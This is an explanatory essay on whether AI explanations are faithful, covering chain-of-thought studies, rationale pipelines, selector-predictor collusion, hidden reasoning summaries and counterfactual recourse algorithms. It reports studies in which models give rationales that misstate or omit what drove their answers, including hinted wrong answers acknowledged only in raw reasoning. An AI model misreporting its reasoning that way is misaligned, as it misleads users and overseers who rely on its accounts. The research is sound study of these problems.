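# Explaining safety-critical AI decisions with written reasons and counterfactuals, and whether the explanations are faithful

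## What a faithful explanation of an AI decision is

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced one output and not another. It can give reasons in words or state what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. Doctors, engineers and regulators want such explanations where a wrong decision can injure someone, and language models write them fluently on request. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports the factors that drove the decision. A fluent explanation may not be faithful, so researchers have had to devise experiments to check.

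In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict heart disease from short patient descriptions. One describes a man in his forties with non-anginal chest pain, a flat ST segment (a feature of the heart's electrical trace), normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. Suppose a second patient has an identical record except that he is in his sixties, and a model predicts heart disease only for him. The model explains this prediction by citing the chest pain and the ST segment, without mentioning age. A faithful explanation should have mentioned age, a point Mayne and colleagues illustrate with a similar pair of patients.

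The model's decision is its output, heart disease or no heart disease. A rationale is a model's written account of why it reached a decision, and the model may write it before or after deciding. A chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. A counterfactual is an altered version of an input, used to examine what the model would have decided instead. The younger man's record is a counterfactual of the older man's. The pair also gives us a counterfactual explanation, which states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In this case, the model would not have flagged the patient if he had been in his forties. The model's decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one decision from inputs that get another, lies somewhere between the two ages.

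The switch is good evidence that age mattered, but a single run does not prove it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can change its output. The pair also does not show that the chest pain was irrelevant, because both men had it and the model may have needed chest pain and age together.

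### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones, and later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They describe systems in which one component decides and a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, supplies the reasons. The generator learns to write what a person would write, and nothing in its training ties the text to what the deciding component computed. Such a system may well produce post-hoc rationalisation, giving reasons for an answer reached on other grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in situations like Jacovi and Goldberg's example, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant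 will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning.

Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a patient may find a rationale convincing because it is full of medical terms, while a doctor sees flawed reasoning or invented findings in it.

Both properties are separate from whether the decision is correct, so eight combinations are possible. The examples below are invented variations on the heart disease case.

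| Decision | Faithful? | Plausible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Yes | The model flags a sick man because of his age and chest pain, and names both. |
| Correct | Yes | No | The model flags a sick man because of a ward code in his record, and names the code. |
| Correct | No | Yes | The model flags a sick man because of his age, and names only the chest pain. |
| Correct | No | No | The model flags a sick man because of his age, and names his normal cholesterol. |
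| Wrong | Yes | Yes | The model flags a healthy man because of his age and chest pain, and names both. |
| Wrong | Yes | No | The model flags a healthy man because it treats normal blood pressure as a danger sign, and states this. |
| Wrong | No | Yes | The model flags a healthy man because of the ward code, and names the chest pain. |
| Wrong | No | No | The model flags a healthy man because of the ward code, and names a test that he never had. |

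A plausible but unfaithful explanation is easy to overlook when the answer is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from research on the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

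### Why faithfulness comes in degrees and does not show in the text

A rationale is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will not match the process. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strict yes-or-no standard is of little use because a single counterexample refutes any method, and critics will always find one. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The heart disease model's rationales might be reliable for patients in their thirties, whom it clears regardless of their other results, but unreliable for patients close to the decision boundary, where a few years' difference in age changes the result.

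Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing a system's rationales with ones written by experts doesn't measure faithfulness either, because experts write down what the system should have considered, which may not be what it did consider. Improvement in users' decisions is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal right answers, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

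Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested part of this argument in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 school-level arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

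In one question, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence whose removal changed the outcome was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader would naturally trace the later sentence to the earlier one that restates the problem, including the distance. Both models solved all the problems easily, so the result may not carry over to tasks where a model needs its written steps to reach the answer. It does show that the parts of a text that reads as a clear argument can depend on one another in ways readers do not see.

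### Four requirements

If reading an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful, a definition of faithfulness needs criteria that an experimenter can check. In the 2026 version of their position paper, Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a chain-of-thought to count as a faithful explanation.

Causal relevance applies to the individual steps of the reasoning. A step is irrelevant if the model gives the same answer after someone replaces it with its negation. Suppose the chain-of-thought for the older patient mentions a flat ST segment. If an experimenter changes this to a normal one and the model still flags him, the statement about the ST segment was irrelevant to the decision.

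Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning in the text. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model calculating the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, when the prompt includes a false hint that these add up to 32. The model may write correct steps and then copy 32 into its last line without mentioning the hint, so the answer does not come from those steps.

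A complete explanation must disclose every critical cause of the decision. The rationale for the older patient is incomplete because it omits age. A sound explanation must follow accepted standards of reasoning, such as the rules of logic or, in a legal case, the law.

Barez and colleagues want a complete explanation to give a correct causal abstraction, not a record of everything the network computed. Such an abstraction is a simplified causal model that keeps the parts on which the output depended and drops the others. Barez and colleagues cite the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argues that an idealised model can be enough for understanding. A record of every multiplication would be useless to a doctor, and because a network computes many things in parallel, any step-by-step text has to leave some of them out.

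People can disagree about which omissions make an explanation unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers often confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They criticize the hint test, which adds a clue to the prompt and, if the clue changes the answer, checks whether the rationale mentions it. A rationale that omits the clue may still be accurate about the causes it names. On this view, the account of the older patient could be accurate but incomplete, if the chest pain did play a part. This is a fair point about terms, but a doctor who relied on that account would wrongly expect the model to flag the younger man as well. Omitting the factor that flips the decision is more serious than omitting a minor one, whether the account is called unfaithful or incomplete.

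Soundness is the most disputable of the four, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful report of bad reasoning will be unsound. If the heart disease model treats normal blood pressure as a danger sign and its explanation includes this, a cardiologist will reject the reasoning and know what is wrong with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg had already insisted that explanations must cover incorrect predictions as well as correct ones.

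In the July 2025 version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) defined a faithful explanation as one that is both procedurally correct (sound) and accurate about the model's decision process. In the 2026 version, they drop soundness from their short definition and write that it is "not a strict requirement", because the model can itself reason incorrectly. Yet they also call all four of their criteria, including soundness, jointly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. Treating soundness as optional seems better, because an explanation can faithfully report unsound reasoning.

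An error in a model's written reasoning can be a useful warning that the reasoning is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct value, 13, without acknowledging the change. Following the written steps would have given the wrong answer, so the model must have reached the right one through steps it did not write down.

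### The human precedent

People also misreport the causes of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation name whatever seems a plausible cause, without observing their own mental processes. They acknowledged that some of the passers-by may have just wanted to avoid looking foolish.

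Later evidence is more favorable to introspection. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with a total of 1,144 participants. People who had chosen between homes or films were often highly accurate about how much weight they had given each feature, and more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices.

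Barez and colleagues draw an analogy to the human findings without claiming that language models think as people do. They also argue that it is fair to ask of a model what nobody asks of a person. In critical fields, other people can check an expert's account against documents and credentials, while readers often accept a chain-of-thought without checking it. Researchers may also examine the inside of a model in ways that law and morality forbid with a person.

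Another objection is that an unfaithful rationale can still be useful. A model might reach the right diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then give the textbook reasons, which would help a doctor verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues grant this but warn that such rationales can hide systematic errors. Someone checking a single diagnosis needs good arguments, and their source matters little, but deciding whether to trust the model with the next patient requires knowing what drives its decisions.

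### How much research relies on faithfulness

Engineers also need faithful explanations. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain-of-thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the chain-of-thought would look for the fault in detection instead of classification.

Researchers measured how often papers treat chain-of-thought as a faithful account of a model's reasoning. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned the technique in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o read excerpts from each paper and sorted them into five levels, from no claim about interpretability to a safety case that depends on visible reasoning. By this classification, 21.7% of the papers had a method or safety argument that would fail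 if the chain-of-thought were unfaithful. The share was 40% in medical AI (14 of 35 papers) and 38% in autonomous systems (14 of 37).

The overall figure is probably too high. One of the researchers classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers. But GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the researcher had placed lower, and a random hundred should contain only about 22 papers in those levels. Most of the ten used chain-of-thought inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without making any explicit claim about interpretability. The researchers added manual checks for medicine and autonomous systems, but the samples are small, so the true shares could be anywhere from about a quarter to a little over half. The shares also depend on the sorting rules. Under the rules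 in the July 2025 version, the share for autonomous systems was 63% (17 of 27).

A second survey found similar gaps in research on all kinds of explanation methods. For their position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, while 56% reported some evaluation of faithfulness. The team also asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project of their own, and nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

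## How models generate written explanations

How a system produces a rationale determines whether the rationale could have influenced the decision. Most systems, including driving models that write reasons, use one of four arrangements. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) classifies systems by what the explanation depends on and whether the decision depends on the explanation.

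| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Can the text influence the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explain | The input, then the input and the answer | An answer, then a rationale | No |
| Reason, then answer | The input, then the input and the rationale | A rationale, then an answer | Yes, but the model may ignore it |
| Select, then answer | The input, then only the selected words | A selection, then an answer | Yes, because nothing else reaches the final step |
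| Two outputs from one network | The input | An answer and a rationale, separately | No |

To state the differences exactly, let x be the input, such as a patient's record, y the decision and e the rationale. p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives decision y for input x.

### Answering first

A model that answers first produces a decision y with probability p(y|x), then a rationale e with probability p(e|x,y). The heart disease model would output "heart disease" for the man in his sixties, then use his record and that verdict to write about his chest pain. The text cannot affect the decision because it is written afterward. The rationale could still be accurate, especially if the same network does both steps and can reuse its earlier internal results, but this arrangement does not ensure that it is.

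A text generator of this kind can learn to write reasons for any answer it is given. Hase and colleagues built one system that relies on this. Its generator writes a separate explanation for every possible answer, including those the system later rejects, and a classifier then scores each answer together with its explanation.

### Reasoning first

A model that reasons first writes a rationale with probability p(e|x) and then decides with probability p(y|x,e). Chain-of-thought works like this. The overall probability of a decision is an average over all the rationales the model might write:

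p(y|x) = Σₑ p(e|x) · p(y|x,e)

The rationale can now influence the decision, but the last term still includes x. The model has the patient's record as input when it answers, so it may give the same answer it would have given from the record alone.

Suppose that in 90% of runs a model writes that the older man's chest pain and flat ST segment suggest disease. In the other 10% it writes that his normal cholesterol and blood pressure suggest he is healthy. Here are two invented models that both do this:

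| | Probability of "heart disease" after the first rationale | After the second rationale | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.908 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.908 |

Both models write each rationale equally often, and both flag the man with an overall probability of 0.908 (0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.89 for model A, and 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.17 for model B). But replacing one rationale with the other changes model A's probability by only 2 percentage points, and model B's by 82. If model A's probability drops to 0.05 for a man in his forties, whichever rationale it writes, then its decision depends mainly on age and hardly at all on the rationale. Someone who reads a single run, with the first rationale followed by "heart disease", cannot tell which model wrote it.

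Even a large effect like model B's does not show that the stated reasons mattered. If the rationale ends with "so he probably has heart disease", the model can copy this verdict into its answer, and the sentences about chest pain may have had no effect. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations reveal the answer, even when the question is withheld, in about 97% of cases in e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and in about 85% in CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions.

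Engineers can force the answer to depend on the rationale by withholding the input from the final step, so that it predicts the answer from the rationale alone. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) tested such pipelines with T5, a language model from Google. One question in CoS-E, a dataset of commonsense questions with human-written rationales, asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The answering model chose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" after reading only the rationale, which said that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. On the harder version of CoS-E, the answering model was right 69% of the time with human-written rationales, while a model that also received the question was right 81% of the time.

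Accuracy fell to 45% when the rationales came from the pipeline's own first model. That model was trained on rationales without being given the answers, but it still had to guess an answer before it could write a rationale for one. Rationales from a model that had also been trained to give answers raised accuracy to 53%. Withholding the input therefore makes the answer depend on the rationale, but the rationale may itself rationalise a guess that the first model made without recording how it was reached.

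### Selecting part of the input

Other systems explain a decision by selecting words from the input instead of writing new text. A selector picks some words z from the input x with probability p(z|x), and a predictor uses only those words to make a decision y with probability p(y|z). Engineers train the two together to predict accurately, usually with penalties that keep the selection short and unbroken. The words left out cannot have contributed to the predictor's decision. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers call this property certification of exclusion.

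This guarantees less than it seems to, because the selector reads the whole input and can encode its own prediction in the words it picks. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives the example of a selector that picks a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other, which would make the predictor very accurate. A heart disease selector could likewise use patients' ages to predict who is sick, then pick "normal cholesterol" for every sick patient and "normal blood pressure" for every healthy one. The selections would correctly show what the predictor used, but omit the ages that determined the decisions.

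Trained systems show signs of this. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a test of an early version of the method on predicting appearance scores from beer reviews. The selector tended to pick color words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most descriptions of appearance start with a color, so the selector could use some colors to signal good scores and others to signal bad ones. This is only a clue, since color is part of a beer's appearance. In a clearer example, which Liu and colleagues admit is cherry-picked, the system selected only a full stop from a positive review.

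Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the selector picked 10% of each review at random. A predictor trained on these snippets still fitted about 95% of the training labels. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time when given the same snippets, so they carried little information about the reviewers' opinions. The predictor trained on snippets also did worse on new reviews, which suggests it had learned chance patterns in the training data. The selector was not rewarded for signalling anything here, so the experiment only shows that a predictor will learn from meaningless snippets. When the two are trained together, training rewards the selector for supplying more of them.

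A pattern t that is unrelated to the label y in the original data, so that p(y|t) = p(y), can still predict the label once a selector g decides when to show it, so that p(y|t,g) differs from p(y). To counter this, Liu and colleagues trained an additional selector to find snippets that push the predictor toward a wrong answer, and trained the predictor to treat those snippets as uninformative. This outperformed earlier selection methods on text and graph datasets. More capable networks may make the problem worse. According to *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023), training for accuracy does not stop a sufficiently powerful selector and predictor from developing a shared code.

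### Two outputs from one network

A single network can also produce the decision y and the rationale e as separate outputs from the input x, with probabilities p(y|x) and p(e|x). In one of Hase and colleagues' systems, a word at the start of the input determines whether the network produces an answer or an explanation. Neither output feeds into the other, so the rationale may support a different answer from the one the network gives.

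Because the answer and the rationale come from the same weights, they might draw on the same processing. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that a large network could learn to answer and explain equally well without using shared information for both. They tested T5 models that output an answer and then a rationale that depends on it. When they added noise, the answers and rationales held up or failed in similar ways, and both depended on similar parts of the input. These results are encouraging, but Wiegreffe and colleagues treat such a link as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A rationale can depend on the same words as the answer and still misstate how they contributed to it.

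### What the training rewards

Early systems learned to explain by imitating people. *e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) added human-written explanations to a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers received each pair with its label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation. In one pair, the first sentence described a woman standing behind a child in a swing, and the second described a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

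Camburu and colleagues trained an answer-first model to minimise a weighted sum of two errors:

L = α · L(label) + (1 − α) · L(explanation)

The first term rewards correct labels, and the second rewards predicting the words that the worker wrote. Neither compares the explanation with the computation that produced the label. During training, the part of the model that writes explanations received the correct label instead of the model's own prediction, so it was trained to justify the correct label whether or not the model had predicted it.

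The model was 84% accurate, the same as without explanations. Camburu and colleagues graded its explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand and found that 35% were correct when the label was right. They also built a model that explained first and then chose a label from the explanation alone. The best version wrote correct explanations 64% of the time, with accuracy just under 82%. They took this as a reason to trust more that its correct labels were chosen for the right reasons. But they graded only whether the explanations were good arguments and didn't measure faithfulness.

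Training a model to write explanations makes some shortcuts easier to detect, because a model that relies on them will often write visibly bad explanations. Given only the second sentence of each pair, one model got 66 of 100 labels right by relying on words that tend to appear with particular labels. A model that had to write explanations from the same sentence got only about 7 of 100 explanations right.

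Prompting made it possible to get rationales without training models on them. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues showed that large language models often answer better if the prompt includes worked examples with the steps written out. Barez and colleagues note that an instruction to think step by step can also elicit such reasoning. Prompting involves no reward and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model continues the text in the style of the examples, using what it learned from predicting text that people had written. Researchers adopted the technique because it improved answers, but that improvement is little evidence that the steps are faithful.

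Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the weights. The model writes a chain-of-thought and an answer, and receives a reward r(y) if the answer is correct. Training raises the expected reward:

Σₑ Σᵧ p(e|x) · p(y|x,e) · r(y)

The reward depends on the answer y and not on the text e that precedes it, so training reinforces any text that comes before a right answer, even if the text misdescribes how the model reached the answer or had no effect on it. On problems that the model cannot solve without written steps, this should favor text that the answer depends on. But nothing directly favors text that is complete or readable. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions and produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read.

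*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) says it is unclear whether training models to reason makes their reasoning more faithful or only more useful, though training that targets faithfulness has improved it in controlled settings. Developers may also reward shorter reasoning to save money. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests whether shortened reasoning still predicts a model's answers to related inputs. Shortening usually made the reasoning less predictive, but the effect depended on the method used, not just the length. Some methods cut the text by 40 to 65% without making it less predictive, and one made it more predictive.

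### Raw reasoning and displayed summaries

Many commercial products show at most a summary of the model's chain-of-thought. A summary can leave out a crucial sentence, so it may mislead the reader even if the chain-of-thought is faithful.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, the company never returns the raw chain-of-thought. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 return a summary only if the developer asks for one, and requests to reproduce the reasoning in the answer may be refused. Anthropic gives preventing misuse as a reason for summarising. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and supplies summaries only on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models also return only the final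 output by default. Even with summaries switched on, some reasoning, such as images, may have no text summary.

The Chinese company DeepSeek does return the chain-of-thought, in a separate field alongside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* guide. OpenAI's own practice differs for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host the model to return its raw reasoning unless the user opts out.

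Access to the raw text does not make it faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates whether a provider discloses the reasoning from whether it reflects the model's computation, and both from whether a monitor can use it to detect bad behavior. But the raw text may contain information that the answer leaves out. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or leaked information, and studied 10,506 cases where the model chose the hinted wrong answer. He searched the raw reasoning and the final answer text for words related to the hint:

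| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases with such words only in the reasoning ranged from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. The larger gpt-oss model used them in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. These figures are rough because words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear without referring to the hint, the search can miss paraphrases, and some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that someone who reads only the answer will often miss a hint that the model wrote about in its reasoning.

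## How algorithms search for counterfactual alternatives

An algorithm can find a counterfactual explanation by running the model on altered copies of an input until one close to the original gets a different decision. A simple program can then turn the difference into a sentence, such as "If your blood pressure had been 160, the model would not have flagged you," without using a text generator. Language models can also write such statements about their own decisions without any search, but then there is no guarantee that the stated change would alter the decision.

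### The search problem

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set out the formula that many later methods extend. They wrote during a dispute over whether EU law gives people a right to explanations, and wanted an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could use without the lender revealing how its model works.

Let f be a trained model, x the original input, x′ an altered version and y′ the output that the person would prefer. The algorithm looks for the x′ that minimises

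λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The search can use the same optimisation software that adjusts the model's weights to fit fixed data during training, but it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed.

The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from the target, and the distance d(x, x′) measures how much the input has changed. The two terms conflict because leaving the input alone makes the distance zero but doesn't change the decision. The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the original input. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

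The distance needs some care because features come in different units. A fall in blood pressure of 20 mmHg is the same as a fall of 2.7 kilopascals, so in raw numbers it is larger than a five-year change in age or smaller, depending on the unit. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance of people's values from the median value. For five patients aged 45, 52, 60, 66 and 75, the median age is 60, the distances from it are 15, 8, 0, 6 and 15, and the MAD is 8 years. A feature that varies widely between people has a large MAD, so the search penalizes a given change to it less. A few extreme values hardly affect the MAD.

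### A worked example

Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of heart disease from age in years and systolic blood pressure in mmHg:

risk = σ(−8 + 0.08 · age + 0.02 · pressure)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any score z into a risk between 0 and 1, and equals 0.5 when the score is zero. The model flags anyone whose risk is above 0.5, so its decision boundary is where the score is zero.

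For a patient aged 60 with a pressure of 180, the score is −8 + 4.8 + 3.6 = 0.4. His risk is about 0.60, and the model flags him. To clear him, a change must lower the score by 0.4. Five fewer years would do this (5 × 0.08 = 0.4), and so would 20 mmHg less pressure (20 × 0.02 = 0.4). With MADs of 8 years and 12 mmHg, the costs are:

| Altered patient | Cost |
|---|---|
| Age 55, pressure 180 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
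| Age 60, pressure 160 | 20/12 = 1.67 |
| Age 57.5, pressure 170 | 2.5/8 + 10/12 = 1.15 |

The nearest counterfactual is the 55-year-old, so the explanation is "If you had been 55, the model would not have flagged you." This is true and may interest a doctor checking the model, but the patient cannot act on it.

The algorithm changes only age because it adds the scaled changes without squaring them. A change of one MAD in age lowers the score by 0.64, while one MAD in pressure lowers it by only 0.24, so getting any of the reduction from pressure would increase the total distance. If the formula squared each scaled change before adding, the closest counterfactual would change both features, age by 4.4 years and pressure by 2.5 mmHg. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because explanations with few changes are easier to understand.

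The role of λ shows up when the search runs with a target of 0.5:

| λ | Age returned | Risk at that age |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.0 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 56.6 | 0.531 |
| 1,000 | 55.2 | 0.503 |

At λ = 10, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the algorithm proposes no change to the patient. As λ grows, the answer approaches 55 without reaching it. Similarly, in Wachter and colleagues' own diabetes example, the counterfactuals for a target of 0.5 have a risk score of 0.51. A practical system therefore has to move the counterfactual past the decision boundary and then check that the decision changes.

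They also showed that a poor distance measure can produce unrealistic counterfactuals. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, the algorithm gave race meaningless fractional and negative values. When they forced race to be one of the two labels in the data, it proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With MAD scaling, it changed the exam score but not the grade average. For both Black students among the five examples, it also changed their race to white, showing that the network's predictions depended on race.

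### Several alternatives instead of one

A patient who hears only about his age might conclude that nothing would help. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a method that searches for k alternatives c₁ to cₖ at once and rewards them for differing from one another. It minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

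The first two parts serve the same purpose as in the earlier formula, but are averaged over the k alternatives. The loss differs slightly because it stops penalising an alternative once the model's score is past the boundary by a set margin. A squared loss with a target of 0 or 1 would keep pushing the score toward complete certainty, which would lead to needlessly large changes to the input.

The last part measures diversity. K is a table with an entry for every pair of alternatives, Kᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)), which is 1 for identical alternatives and shrinks as they move apart. With two alternatives, the determinant det(K) is 1 − K₁₂². For the flagged patient, using the same distances as before, the alternatives with ages 55 and 54 are only 0.125 apart, so K₁₂ is 0.89 and the determinant is 0.21. The 55-year-old with a pressure of 180 and the 60-year-old with a pressure of 160 are 2.29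 apart, so K₁₂ is 0.30 and the determinant is 0.91. DiCE rewards a larger determinant, so it is more likely to return the second pair, even though its members are farther from the patient on average.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, credit, loans and bail. Nearly all its alternatives flipped the decision, even when they asked for ten, while simpler methods returned more duplicates or failures as the number requested grew. However, DiCE's alternatives lay farther from the original. For one defendant, the model would have recommended bail if he had been Caucasian, or if the charge had been a misdemeanor instead of a felony. Someone auditing the model for bias can use these facts, although the defendant cannot. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on DiCE.

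### Changes a person can make

Diversity makes a usable answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, address this by limiting the search. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that are actionable, meaning that the person can change them. Their algorithm finds the cheapest action a that gives the desired decision:

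minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The set A(x) contains only the changes open to this person. Age may be fixed, and a doctorate can be gained but not lost. If age is fixed for the flagged patient, the answer becomes a pressure of 160.

For linear models, which add up weighted features as the heart disease model does, their solver either finds the easiest allowed action or proves that none exists. Suppose a patient is 85. His score reaches zero only at a blood pressure of 60 mmHg, which would be a medical emergency. If the lowest allowed pressure is 100, the solver proves that he has no recourse, meaning that the model will flag him whatever he does. A search like Wachter and colleagues' can't prove this, because it can miss an answer that exists.

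Ustun and colleagues used the solver to audit credit models. In data on 30,000 people, they varied a setting that controls how many features the model uses. This barely affected accuracy, but at some values the model left people with no way to get approved, because it used a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A feature recording recent defaults would let people recover. In a different dataset, removing people under 35 from the training data made recourse much harder for young adults. The median young adult who was turned down had to move some feature by at least 66 percentile points, compared with 14 when the training data included people under 35.

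### The side effects of acting

Advice based on a counterfactual usually assumes that a person can change one feature while the others stay put. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show how this can go wrong. In their example, a bank approves a loan if

salary + 5 · savings ≥ $225,000

Suppose an applicant needs a total of $225,000, calculated as salary plus five times savings. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to savings, which raises the total by $2.50. A $10,000 raise is then enough, so the $25,000 raise in the standard explanation is two and a half times as large as necessary.

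The side effects of a change can also cancel its benefit. A model of rice yields might recommend a field at a higher altitude, but higher fields are colder, so the predicted yield may not improve after the move.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of altered records. They use a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others, to work out what record each action would produce, and then look for the action that gets the desired decision with the least effort. In German credit data, the older approach's advice for one 32-year-old man was to wait six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 rejected applicants, the older advice required on average 39% more effort for one type of model and 65% more for another, by their measure.

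These savings depend on the causal equations being right, and Karimi and colleagues fitted theirs to the data with simple linear regressions. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), later work proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though knowing only which features affect which is enough to find actions that will probably succeed. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models because they considered accurate ones too hard to build and to explain to the public, and unnecessary for a person who only wants to check whether the decision relied on wrong data. Their reasoning is a good defence of using counterfactuals to explain a decision, but not of using them to advise people on how to change it.

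### Text and images

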